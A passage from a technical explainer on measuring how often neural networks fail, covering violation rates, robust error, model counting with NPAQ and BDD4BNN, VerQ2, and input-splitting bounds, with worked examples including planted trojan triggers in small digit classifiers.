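Marzari and colleagues define the violation rate as a ratio of two counts, which requires a finite grid of inputs. If inputs have two decimal places, the unit square contains 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The narrow network fails on 55 of them (0.54%) and the wide network on 5,050 (49.5%). These percentages are close to the true areas, even though the grid is coarse. Their own example network, which outputs −5 for the input (1, 0), fails on 8,951 points (87.7%).

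One practical use of the violation rate is to compare networks. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to property 2 in 35 of the ACAS Xu networks. All 35 get the same verdict, but an engineer could rank them by violation rate to decide which to retrain first.

Another reason is that some failures are expected. Baluta and colleagues point out that training is partly random, and that designers usually claim only that a system works with high probability. One bad input doesn't refute that claim, but many might. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network is unlikely to be perfect, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell.

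### Distance and worst output don't settle the share

Worst-case methods can produce more than a yes or no. They can find the worst output, and checks at several perturbation budgets can narrow down the distance to the nearest counterexample. Neither of these determines the share of inputs that fail. Take two networks whose inputs lie between −1 and 1 and whose output should be 0:

- the half-space network, y = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5)
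- the spike network, y = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5 − 100·|x₂|)

(An ordinary ReLU network can compute |x₂| as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂).)

For both networks, the counterexamples nearest the centre (0, 0) lie just past (0.5, 0), and the worst output is 0.5, at (1, 0). But the half-space network fails everywhere to the right of x₁ = 0.5, which is 25% of the square. The spike network fails only on a sliver that starts at (0.5, 0) and widens to 0.01 at the edge. The sliver has an area of 0.0025 in a square of area 4, so the violation rate is 0.0625%, 400 times smaller than the half-space network's.

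Knowing that a counterexample was easy to find also doesn't help us estimate the share of inputs that fail. The narrow network fails when x₁ + x₂ − 1.9 is positive, and the gradient of that sum points in the direction (1, 1) everywhere in the square. A search that follows the gradient within the square will find a counterexample from any starting point, even though 99.5% of starting points are not counterexamples.

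Some critics of the binary verdict want to grade failures by severity. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, arrange the possible outputs in a hierarchy. For example, a robot that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign does better than one that reads "50 mph", because it has at least recognised a safety-critical sign. This is useful where some errors are worse than others, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. The half-space and spike networks have the same range of outputs, so a grade based on which outputs are possible can't distinguish them.

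### Failing neighbours and vulnerable inputs

People often confuse the violation rate with the robust error. The violation rate is the share of one region, such as the unit square or the neighbourhood of one photograph, where the network fails. The robust error is the share of a population of inputs, such as all the photographs a classifier might receive, that the network already misclassifies or that an attacker can get it to misclassify within the perturbation budget.

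Robust error goes back to a measure that Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They started from the distance ρ(f, x) between an input x and the nearest input to which the network f gives a different label. The adversarial frequency is the probability that this distance is within the budget for an input drawn at random from the population D:

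φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε], with x drawn from D

They estimated adversarial frequency as the share of test images with ρ ≤ ε. Adversarial severity is the average of ρ over the inputs with ρ ≤ ε. They considered frequency more important, since a network with a low adversarial frequency is robust most of the time.

Like local robustness, adversarial frequency does not depend on whether the network classified the original image correctly. If the network gives the same wrong label to an image and everything in its neighbourhood, that image counts towards the robust error but not the adversarial frequency.

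Suppose the population for the small networks is the unit square, with every point equally likely, and an attacker can raise each coordinate by up to 0.05, even past the edge of the square. The best attack always raises both coordinates by the full amount, which adds 0.1 to their sum. The narrow network is vulnerable wherever x₁ + x₂ is above 1.8. This region is a triangle with perpendicular sides of 0.2 and an area of 0.02, so the robust error is 2%. The wide network is vulnerable wherever the sum is above 0.9. Its safe region is a triangle with perpendicular sides of 0.9 and an area of 0.405, so the robust error is 59.5%.

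A random fault does less damage than an attacker with the same budget. If chance picks each increase evenly between 0 and 0.05, the failure rates are:

| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | violated | violated |
| Violation rate of the square | 0.5% | 50% |
| Failure rate after a random increase | 1.1% | 54.9% |
| Robust error against an attacker | 2% | 59.5% |

The attacker quadruples the narrow network's share but raises the wide network's by only about a fifth, so no fixed factor converts a violation rate into a robust error. (With thousands of inputs instead of two, the increase can be far larger.)

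We can also calculate the violation rate for the neighbourhood of a single input, which here is the set of points the attacker could reach from it. At (0.905, 0.905), 2% of the possible increases make the narrow network fail, compared with 98% at (0.945, 0.945). The attacker succeeds at both points, so both count equally towards the robust error.

In a real network the two kinds of share can be very different. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it labelled 94.85% of the test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%. They also made copies of the correctly classified images with random noise that changed each pixel value by at most 0.03. The network still classified 97.64% of the noisy copies correctly, and for 89.82% of the images, no more than 1% of the copies failed.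 This network might be acceptable where the only concern is camera noise, but it should not be used where someone may attack it.

Improving the figure for random noise doesn't necessarily improve accuracy under attack. Training the same type of network on noisy images raised that figure from 97.64% to 99.12%, but accuracy under the strongest attacks stayed close to zero. Training on attacked images raised both, to 99.63% for random noise and about 46% under AutoAttack, although accuracy on clean images fell to 83.83%.

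### Checking every image in the test set

Defenders of worst-case verification can fairly reply that a verifier can be run on many inputs. A single verdict doesn't give the share of inputs that fail, but counting the verdicts for every image in a test set gives an estimate of the robust error. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset in this way, as the fraction of inputs that a complete verifier proves robust.

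The usual version of this figure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. It can only underestimate the true share, because a verifier may run out of time on an image that has no counterexample. Accuracy under attack can only overestimate it, because an attack may miss counterexamples. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note that even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, so an attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. Accuracy under attack is therefore never below certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, and the true figure lies between the two.

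Robustness estimates based only on attacks can mislead. Bastani and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on counterexamples from one search algorithm. The new network appeared more robust than the old one when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with their own, more accurate algorithm.

Ladner and colleagues break down the results of α,β-CROWN's 60,000 robustness queries by network. For one CIFAR-10 network, the verifier checked 10,000 test images with a budget of 2/255. The network classified 83.54% of the images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.04%. It ran out of time on another 6.58%. A misclassified image is its own counterexample and needs no long search, so the timeouts should all be among the correctly classified images. That gives four groups:

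- 66.04% correct and proved robust
- 6.58% correct but undecided
- 10.92% correct, with a counterexample nearby
- 16.46% wrong before any attack

If every undecided image is robust, the robust error on the test set is 10.92% + 16.46% = 27.38%. If none of them is, it is 33.96%. These limits are exact for the 10,000 images, apart from any errors in the verifier, but the population is larger than the test set. For a share p measured on n randomly drawn images, the usual 95% margin is

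1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 10,000, this is about 0.9 percentage points at either limit. The robust error for the population is therefore between about 26.5% and 34.9%, if the test images are a fair sample and nobody used them to tune the network. Most of the uncertainty comes from the undecided images, so a faster verifier would reduce it more than a larger test set would.

Undecided images can also make comparisons between networks misleading, because certified accuracy partly measures how easy a network is to verify. A second CIFAR-10 network, with wider layers, was correct on 85.37% of the images and had a certified accuracy of only 60.28%. It may well be more robust than the first network, although its certified accuracy makes it look clearly less so. The verifier left 14.33% of the images undecided, so the second network's robust error on the test set could be anywhere from 25.39%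 to 39.72%.

Worst-case verification does give a share of images, and for many security questions that is the right measure. But it doesn't give the violation rate around any single image unless that rate is zero. The 66.04% of images with a proof have no failing neighbours. For the 10.92% with a counterexample, only one failing neighbour is known, so the rate could be like the 2% at (0.905, 0.905) or the 98% at (0.945, 0.945). The undecided images may or may not have a failing neighbour. More test images would not change this, because each image contributes one yes or no.

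The certified figure puts an upper limit on the average failure rate. Proved images have a failure rate of zero and every other image has a rate of at most 100%, so the average over the test set is at most 33.96%. For the ordinary network in *PRBench*, where attacks succeeded on every image, the same reasoning gives a limit of 100%, which is uninformative. That network's measured failure rate under noise was 2.36% on the images it classified correctly.

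### Who picks the input

The right measure depends on who or what picks the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish attackers who can submit any input from attackers who receive an input and may only alter it. In their spam example, one spammer wants to get any content past the filter, while another has to deliver a particular message.

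An attacker who chooses the whole input needs only one counterexample. The narrow and wide networks are equally vulnerable to this attacker, because (1, 1) defeats both every time. A low violation rate offers no protection once the attacker has found such an input. The defender needs a proof that covers every input the attacker could submit, and a yes or no is the right answer for that purpose.

For an attacker who has to start from a given input, the relevant measure is the robust error, the probability that the input is vulnerable. The real success rate may be lower, since robust error assumes that the attacker finds a counterexample whenever one exists. It may also be higher if the attacker gets several chances. On the CIFAR-10 network above, at least 27.38% of the test images are vulnerable or already misclassified. If an attacker has ten images drawn at random and needs only one to work,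 the probability that at least one is vulnerable or already misclassified is at least 1 − 0.7262¹⁰, or about 96%.

The perturbation budget also has to match what the attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues complain that most research on defences against small perturbations doesn't correspond to any concrete security threat. They describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and want to get past an automated copyright filter. The pirates can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can watch the fight. Robust error measured at 2/255 is of very little use for predicting whether they would get past the filter.

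When there is no attacker, inputs go wrong by chance, for example through sensor noise, and the violation rate is the natural measure. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strong here, since real inputs come from distributions that no adversary controls. They require only that a network be robust with at least a chosen probability. Webb and colleagues defend the violation rate on similar grounds, but concede it may be the wrong measure against a capable adversary. The distance to the closest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

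### Every share needs a weighting

The figure of 0.5% for the narrow network rests on an assumption, namely that every point in the square is equally likely. Webb and colleagues make this choice explicit. Their definition includes an input model p, a probability distribution over the inputs under consideration, and the violation rate is the probability that an input drawn from p is a counterexample:

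violation rate = ∫ 1[x is a counterexample] p(x) dx

The bracket is 1 for a counterexample and 0 otherwise. If p is uniform, the integral is the failing area divided by the total area.

A different p can greatly change the violation rate, even though the network stays the same. Suppose 90% of the inputs that the narrow network receives are spread evenly over the corner square where both coordinates are above 0.9, and the rest fall elsewhere. The failing triangle covers half of that square, so the violation rate is 45%. If no inputs land in that square, the rate is 0%.

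Some comparisons between networks hold for any weighting p of the inputs. The wide network fails on every input where the narrow one fails, so the narrow one can't have a higher failure rate. If each network fails on some inputs that the other handles correctly, the choice of p can determine which one looks better.

Even around a single photograph, the failure rate depends on the type of random noise, and no type is a neutral choice, so a quoted rate has to name the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested their ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three common types. At a radius of 0.08, the network failed on 23.8% of the copies with uniform noise, 38.1% with Gaussian noise and 39.0% with Laplace noise.

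Robust error also depends on a weighting, because the test set stands in for a population. The limits of 27.38% and 33.96% apply to images like those in CIFAR-10 and may not hold for images taken in fog. If a proof shows that no input in a region fails, the violation rate is zero under every weighting of that region, which a measured share can't guarantee.

Uniform weighting remains the default, largely because it is simple. It can be a strange choice for physical systems. In an ACAS Xu property, for example, it treats every combination of angle, distance and speed as equally likely, which isn't true of real flights. Baluta and colleagues also count all inputs equally. Their method could in principle give each input its own weight, but they leave this to future work.

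## Counting the failing inputs with logic solvers

Counting the inputs that fail is simplest when there are finitely many. A binarized neural network has finitely many because every input, weight and neuron output takes one of two values. Engineers use these networks in small devices because they run fast and need little memory. Each input is a string of bits, so the violation rate depends on how many strings make a logical formula true. Logicians call this problem model counting, and they had written programs for it long before anyone applied them to neural networks.

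Baluta and colleagues founded this line of work in 2019 with a tool called NPAQ. It translates a binarized network and a property into a single formula and passes it to an existing counting program. NPAQ was the first counting method for neural networks that guaranteed a limit on its error.

### From a neuron to a threshold

A neuron in a binarized network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs one value if the total is high enough and the other if it is not. In an example that Baluta and colleagues work through, a neuron has three inputs, each +1 or −1, with weights of 1 and a bias of −2. A step called batch normalization then rescales the total with constants from training. The neuron outputs 1 when

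0.8 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

This simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. We replace each input with a bit b that is 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, so that x = 2b − 1. The condition becomes b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 1.065. A sum of bits is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to 2 doesn't change the neuron's output, which is 1 exactly when at least two of the three bits are 1.

Each neuron thus reduces to a threshold constraint of the form "at least k of these n conditions hold". For an input with weight −1, the condition is that its bit is 0.

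The full example has three input bits, which from here on are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and five neurons. The network outputs 1 only if all five neurons do. Two of them do all the work:

- at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1
- at least one of these holds: x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 or x₃ = 1

The network therefore outputs 1 for 011, 101 and 111, and 0 for the other five inputs.

In a trojan attack, an attacker tampers with a network so that inputs containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, produce an output the attacker has chosen. Suppose the trigger is x₃ = 1 and the chosen output is 0. The solver then counts the inputs that satisfy "x₃ = 1 and the output is 0". Four inputs contain the trigger, and in the original network only 001 gives 0, so the count is 1. If the attacker disconnects x₂ from the first neuron, that neuron requires both x₁ and x₃ to be 1. Now 011 also gives 0, and the count rises to 2.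 If the attacker instead disables the three redundant neurons, the network still computes its original function and the count stays at 1. A yes-or-no verifier would return "satisfiable" for all three networks.

### Solutions that the encoding adds

Counting programs usually take input in conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses like those in a 3-SAT puzzle, except that each clause can have any number of alternatives. Writing "at least 50 of these 100 bits are 1" directly in this form would take an astronomical number of clauses, so encoders add helper variables for intermediate results. These variables don't affect whether a solution exists, but they can change the number of solutions.

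Take the tampered neuron, which requires x₁ and x₃ both to be 1. NPAQ's encoding works by sorting the bits. Here it needs a helper y₁ for "at least one of them is 1" and a helper y₂ for "both are 1". In plain words, the clauses are:

- if y₁ = 1, then x₁ = 1 or x₃ = 1
- if y₂ = 1, then x₁ = 1
- if y₂ = 1, then x₃ = 1
- y₂ = 1

The last three force x₁ and x₃ to be 1 but leave y₁ free to be 0 or 1, so the formula has two solutions, although only one setting of the inputs satisfies the neuron's condition. Ten free helpers would make the count 1,024 times too large. The number of free helpers can vary from one input to another, so dividing by a constant wouldn't correct the count.

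The remedy is projected model counting, which counts the different settings of the input variables that appear in at least one solution and ignores the helpers. In the example there is one such setting, as there should be. Baluta and colleagues identify two conditions that make this count correct, which together they call equi-witnessability:

- every solution of the original formula extends to at least one solution of the encoded formula
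- every solution of the encoded formula, with the helpers removed, is a solution of the original

The usual standard for encodings is weaker, requiring only that both formulas have a solution or neither does. NPAQ's encoding provably meets the stronger standard, and still does when two such encodings are joined with "and". NPAQ can therefore encode a network one neuron at a time without changing the count.

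### Why counting is harder than finding

Problems in NP involve deciding whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution is quick to check. Problems in #P (pronounced "sharp P") involve counting such solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P.

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting for binarized networks is #P-hard by encoding logical formulas as networks. Each clause with three alternatives becomes a neuron that activates when at least one of three conditions holds, and the "and" of n clauses becomes a neuron that activates only when all n hold. The resulting network outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true, so a fast method for counting those inputs would also count the formula's solutions quickly.

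For ReLU networks, Marzari and colleagues reuse the conversion from 3-SAT with which Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete. Each solution of the 3-SAT formula corresponds to exactly one counterexample, so counting counterexamples is #P-hard. On their finite grid of inputs, the problem is also in #P, because running the network on an input quickly shows whether it is a counterexample, and counting is therefore #P-complete.

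Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. If a formula contains no "not", setting every variable to true satisfies it. Yet Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) note in their survey, *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, that counting the solutions of such formulas is still intractable in general. Like NP-completeness, this intractability concerns the worst case.

Approximate counting is also hard. If the true count is 0, the only number within a factor of 1.8 of it is 0, so a program that always got within that factor would also decide whether any counterexample exists. A fast program of this kind would solve NP-complete problems quickly, so there probably isn't one. But approximate counters use SAT solvers, which search for satisfying assignments and often work well on NP-complete problems in practice.

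### Counting one random cell

Suppose a formula has a million solutions, too many for a solver to list. An approximate counter adds a random parity constraint. It selects each input bit with probability 1/2, then flips a coin to decide whether the number of 1s among the selected bits must be odd or even. Each solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, so about half remain. After 14 such constraints, about 61 should be left.

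The solver can list the remaining solutions. It finds one, adds a clause that excludes it, and repeats until it proves that there are no more. If 58 solutions remain after 14 constraints, the estimate is 58 × 2¹⁴ = 950,272. In general, if n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n · 2ᵐ.

An unlucky cut could leave far too many or far too few solutions, but the mathematics of parity makes this rare. For any two different solutions, whether one survives is independent of whether the other does. The variance of n is therefore no larger than its mean μ, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

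Pr(|n − μ| ≥ tμ) ≤ 1 / (t²μ)

An estimate can be off by more than a factor of 1.8 only if t is at least 0.44. With μ = 61, the chance of that is at most about 8%. The counter lowers this chance further by repeating the procedure with fresh constraints and taking the median of the estimates.

For a true count N and an estimate r, the full guarantee is

Pr[N / (1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε) · N] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerance on the count, not the perturbation budget, and δ is the probability that the estimate falls outside that tolerance. A smaller ε requires larger cells, and a smaller δ requires more repetitions. The same guarantee holds whether failing inputs are common or extremely rare. Plain random sampling can't match this with a fixed number of samples, though NPAQ's test problems may not have required that advantage.

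Baluta and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 almost throughout. These settings guarantee that an estimate falls within a factor of 1.8 of the true value at least 80% of the time.

### What NPAQ counted

They tested 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. These produced 1,056 formulas:

| Question | Networks | Formulas | Inputs to count over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped pixels | 4 | 480 | 5,051 to 75 million |
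| Flipped pixels after hardening | 16 | 480 | 5,051 |
| Planted triggers | 60 | 60 | 2⁹⁶ |
| Bias on census data | 4 | 36 | 2⁶⁶ |

NPAQ solved 1,025 of the formulas (97.1%) within the limit of 24 hours per formula, using one processor core and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 came from the largest of the four network designs, which has three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. Solving time depended little on how many solutions a formula had.

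### Flipped pixels

The image networks classify handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white. They are poor classifiers, with accuracies of 76–88%. For each network, Baluta and colleagues took 30 test images and counted the altered versions that received a different label from the original. These are the average shares, with the number of images that timed out in brackets:

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
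|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 16.47% | 17.48% | 22.27% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 21.74% | 23.69% | 27.91% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 14.85% | 16.28% | 24.04% (4) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 16.03% (1) | 21.17% (4) | 38.70% (17) |

These are violation rates around single images, so an attacker who can search for a failing input would succeed much more often. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) later checked all 960 pixel formulas, including those for the hardened networks, and found that only 125 had no solution. In the other 87%, at least one permitted set of flips changes the label.

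Baluta and colleagues conclude that the network with 100 hidden neurons has fewer failing inputs than the other three, despite its low accuracy. This contradicts their own figures, in which the 100-and-50 network has a lower share at up to four flips. The difference between those two networks is also too small to establish which has fewer failing inputs. At up to two flips, the averages are 561 and 518 failing versions per image. Even if every estimate is within its tolerance of a factor of 1.8, the true averages could be anywhere from 312 to 1,010 and from 288 to 932, respectively. Two estimates must differ by a factor of more than 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 for the guarantee to establish which count is larger.

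Estimating these counts was unnecessary, because a computer can run the network on every version of an image and get the exact number. An image of 100 pixels has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 versions within two flips, which a computer can check almost instantly. For five flips, there are about 75 million versions. Running the largest network on all of them takes about 4 trillion multiplications and additions, which a graphics card can do in seconds. For 17 of the 30 images, NPAQ ran for 24 hours on that network at five flips without finishing.

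Those timeouts also make the 38.70% figure less reliable, because it covers only the other 13 images. The average over all 30 could be anywhere from 16.8%, if none of the altered versions of the 17 missing images failed, to 73.4%, if all of them did. Baluta and colleagues remark that the most accurate network also has the most failing inputs, but this depends on the five-flip figure. With fewer flips, the 50-and-20 network has a higher share of failing inputs.

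They also tested two ways of hardening a network by training it on attacked images. The first generates the attacked images once and adds them to the training set, while the second generates new ones throughout training and replaces half of each batch with them. Of the 16 hardened networks, 11 had more failing inputs within two flips than the unhardened network of the same design. This fits an earlier suggestion that binarized networks may be more robust without hardening. But the largest increase was from 518 to 961, a factor of 1.86, so the guarantee doesn't establish that any of the 11 increases is real. Here too, running the networks on all 5,051 versions of each of the 30 images would have given exact counts for those images.

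### A trigger that works on digits and fails on noise

A trigger is a fixed pattern in 4 of the 100 pixels. The other 96 are free, so 2⁹⁶ inputs carry each trigger. That is too many to run through a network, so the experiments with planted triggers need a counter. Baluta and colleagues planted triggers in all four network designs, aiming at five target digits, and saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 rounds of retraining. They then compared two success rates: the share of test images carrying the trigger that received the target label, and the same share among *all* inputs carrying the trigger.

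The two rates can differ greatly. After 30 rounds, in a network with 100 hidden neurons and "9" as the target, the trigger worked on 77.70% of the test images but only 0.19% of all inputs carrying it. The counting tolerance, a factor of 1.8, can't explain this gap, because it would raise 0.19% to only 0.34%.

Nearly all of the 2⁹⁶ inputs look like random black and white speckle, and only a tiny fraction look like digits. The retraining used pictures of digits, so the network had no reason to learn to respond to the trigger on speckle. A network that spread speckle evenly over the ten digits would label 10% of it "9", so this one gives that label unusually rarely. An attacker would stamp the trigger on real images, so 77.70% is a better forecast for an attack than 0.19%, which badly underestimates the danger.

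By contrast, in one of the largest networks, with "5" as the target, the trigger worked on 25.39% of all inputs carrying it but on only 11.96% of the test images.

Baluta and colleagues suggest that attackers could use the count to choose the best moment to stop retraining. For 10 of the 20 combinations of design and target, the version with the highest success rate over all inputs differed from the one with the highest rate on test images. The rate over all inputs would matter to an attacker who expects to submit images of speckle, but such an attacker seems unlikely.

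### Bias in income predictions

The census experiment uses 48,842 records, each with 14 attributes such as age, education and occupation. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Baluta and colleagues encoded each record as 66 bits, then asked how often the prediction changes when one sensitive attribute changes and everything else stays the same. As with the triggers, the count includes every possible record, most of which don't describe a real person.

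On average, the prediction changed for about 19% of records. The direction of the change was less consistent across designs. When the gender changed from female to male, the design with one hidden layer of 100 neurons raised its prediction for 9.13% of records and lowered it for 2.07%. The largest design, trained on the same data, raised it for 5.84% and lowered it for 10.19%.

By the rule of 3.24, the guarantee supports the first result, where the two shares differ by a factor of 4.4, but not the second, where they differ by a factor of 1.7. It supports none of the four results for race. It supports all the results for marital status, but the table of results contradicts the accompanying text. A change from married to divorced mostly lowers the predicted income in the table but raises it according to the text.

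These results also allow a check on NPAQ's accuracy. For each network and attribute, the prediction must stay the same, rise or fall, so the three shares should add up to 100%. NPAQ estimated each share separately, and the totals range from 98.4% to 103.05%. Baluta and colleagues recounted three of the census formulas with a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.8. The counts changed by 3%, 5% and 9%, while the computation took 16 times as long on average.

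The actual errors are therefore probably a few per cent, far smaller than the guarantee allows, so the gap between 561 and 518 failing inputs may be real for the 30 images used. But the sample is small, and a difference of 8% could easily vanish on another 30 images.

### Exact counts from decision diagrams

An exact counter needs no tolerance. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) converts a binarized network into binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that read one bit at each box and end in "yes" or "no". Two boxes merge into one if they give the same answer for every setting of the remaining bits.

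Threshold constraints suit this format because their diagrams stay small. In the diagram for "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1", the first box tests x₁. If x₁ is 1, at least one of the other two bits must be 1, which can happen in three ways. If x₁ is 0, both of the others must be 1, which can happen in one way, so there are four solutions. Each box only has to record how many bits are left and how many 1s are still needed, so "at least k of n" takes roughly k(n − k) boxes instead of 2ⁿ. A single pass through the finished diagram gives the count.

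Combining the diagrams for all the neurons and layers takes the most computation, because the result can grow enormously. To limit this, BDD4BNN considers only the values that each layer can actually produce for the chosen region of inputs. It also builds a separate diagram for each class, which shows how many inputs go to each wrong label. This is useful when some mistakes matter more than others. For example, Zhang and colleagues say that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable, but mistaking a tree for a car isn't.

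The tool can also find the largest number of flips for which the failing share stays below a chosen limit. The search can't rely on the share rising with the number of flips. A larger neighbourhood contains at least as many failing inputs, but it also contains more inputs in total, so the share can fall.

BDD4BNN handled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons in four layers and up to 784 inputs, enough for a handwritten digit at its full size of 28 × 28 pixels. Where the two could be compared, it was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ's approach, and its counts were exact. NPAQ handled networks with more hidden neurons, however, up to 400.

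### Networks with 8-bit numbers

Many devices run quantized networks, which store each number in only a few bits. Binarized networks are the extreme case. *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks* (Downing, Eiers and colleagues) uses a tool called VerQ2 to count failing inputs for networks with 8-bit numbers.

VerQ2 treats the network as a program and follows every path through it, a technique known as symbolic execution. Each hidden neuron creates three branches: its total is at most 0 and it outputs 0, its total exceeds the largest number that fits in 8 bits and it outputs that number, or its total lies in between. A solver discards branches that no input can reach. Each remaining path ends with a set of inequalities over whole numbers, which includes the exact effect of rounding. VerQ2 counts the failing inputs on each path by finding one, excluding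 it and looking for the next, then adds up the counts.

Downing and colleagues illustrate the method with two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. They let two measurements vary, each over 33 values, which gives 1,089 inputs. Network A misclassified 12 of these and network B 273.

Over 11 such regions, the average failing share was 9.6% for A and 4.6% for B, so it would be a mistake to conclude that A is more robust. The region in the illustration seems to have been B's worst, because 273 of 1,089 is 25.1%, B's highest share in the set. A's highest share was 57.3%.

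In a harder case, the tool found that exactly 374 of 2,951,578,112 inputs fail, or about one in 8 million. Random testing would almost certainly miss them all unless it tried millions of inputs.

Such successes are uncommon, however. In a test with 160 regions and 11 varying measurements, VerQ2 finished the count for 119, usually in about a minute. It found failing inputs in only five of those. The other 114 had none, so the result was an ordinary worst-case proof. In the remaining 41 regions, the tool stopped early and could report only a minimum number of failures. The networks were also tiny, with at most 70 hidden neurons. VerQ2 lists failing inputs one at a time, so it works best when there are few or none.

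### Faster counters

Much of NPAQ's running time comes from the translation into clauses. A network with a few hundred neurons can become a formula with millions of variables and clauses, nearly all of which express thresholds. Yang and colleagues removed this step by building a solver that handles thresholds directly. For each neuron, the solver tracks how many conditions are already true and how many are still undecided. For example, a neuron that must output 1 may need five true conditions. If three are true and only two are undecided, the solver can infer, without any clauses or helper variables, that both undecided ones must be true.

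They put this solver inside an approximate counter and ran it on NPAQ's 960 pixel formulas, with the same tolerance of 0.8 and failure probability of 0.2. Each counter had 5,000 seconds per formula, or about 83 minutes:

| Counter | Type | Formulas counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak | exact, with clauses | 424 |
| ApproxMC | approximate, with clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate, with linear inequalities over bits | 816 |
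| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate, with thresholds built in | 868 |

The same experiments show how much harder it is to count failing inputs than to decide whether any exist. The new solver decided each of the 960 formulas within 75 seconds, but the counter built on it failed to finish 92 of them in 5,000 seconds.

Yang and colleagues also addressed errors in the tools. Their counter can produce a certificate that lists the solutions it found in each cell. A separate, formally verified program checks these solutions and has the solver prove that the cell contains no others. A verified proof checker then confirms each proof. The counter and the checker both finished for 827 of the 960 formulas, compared with 41 for the older version based on clauses. The older version's certificates had to record a value for every helper variable. A successful check confirms that the counter followed its procedure,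 but the procedure is random, so the estimate can still miss by more than the tolerance. While building the system, the team found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing had not revealed.

These advances made counting faster and more trustworthy but did not extend it to larger networks. The 960 formulas date from 2019 and come from networks with at most about 51,000 parameters, while yes-or-no verifiers at VNN-COMP 2026 handled a network with 138 million.

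## Guaranteed bounds from splitting the input space

Most networks have real-valued inputs and weights, so counters for binarized networks don't apply to them. Binarizing the network first doesn't help because, as Marzari and colleagues note, the binarized network can fail on different inputs from the original. But an ordinary worst-case verifier can measure how much of an input region fails if we run it on many small pieces of the region.

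For each piece, the verifier tries to prove either that no input fails or that every input fails. If it can prove neither, the piece stays undecided and we cut it up further. The sizes of the pieces, as shares of the whole region, give bounds that hold at every stage:

share proved failing ≤ violation rate ≤ 100% − share proved safe

The narrow network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9), should output 0 on the unit square. Cutting both inputs at 0.9 makes four boxes. In three of them, x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 1.9, so they are safe. The fourth, where both inputs are above 0.9, has 1% of the area and contains both safe and failing inputs, so the violation rate is between 0% and 1%.

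Cutting the corner square at 0.95 in both directions gives four boxes, each with 0.25% of the total area. The lower left box is safe, the upper right one fails (except at a single point, which has no area), and the other two are undecided. The bounds on the failure rate are now 0.25% and 0.75%. Splitting the two undecided boxes in the same way tightens the bounds to 0.375% and 0.625%. The true rate is 0.5%. Each round halves the gap between the bounds but doubles the number of undecided boxes, because it takes more small boxes than large ones to cover the diagonal line between safe and failing inputs.

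### Exact counting by repeated halving

Marzari and colleagues turn this idea into an exact algorithm that can use any sound and complete verifier. For each box, the algorithm runs the usual query for a bad output. If that query is unsatisfiable, the whole box is safe. Otherwise, it runs a second query with the postcondition negated, which looks for a good output. If that one is unsatisfiable, the whole box fails. If both queries have solutions, the algorithm halves the box and repeats the process on each half. On a finite grid of inputs, this has to end because a single point can't produce both a good and a bad output.

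The number of queries grows very fast. Counting is #P-complete, so some difficulty was expected, but the algorithm was slow even on tiny networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With two inputs, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours on any of the three networks tested.

The two-input networks didn't really need the algorithm. The main experiments used a grid with three decimal places, which has about a million points for two inputs. A computer can run a small network on all of them in seconds. For five inputs the grid has about 10¹⁵ points, so trying them all isn't practical either.

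### Why every extra input costs so much

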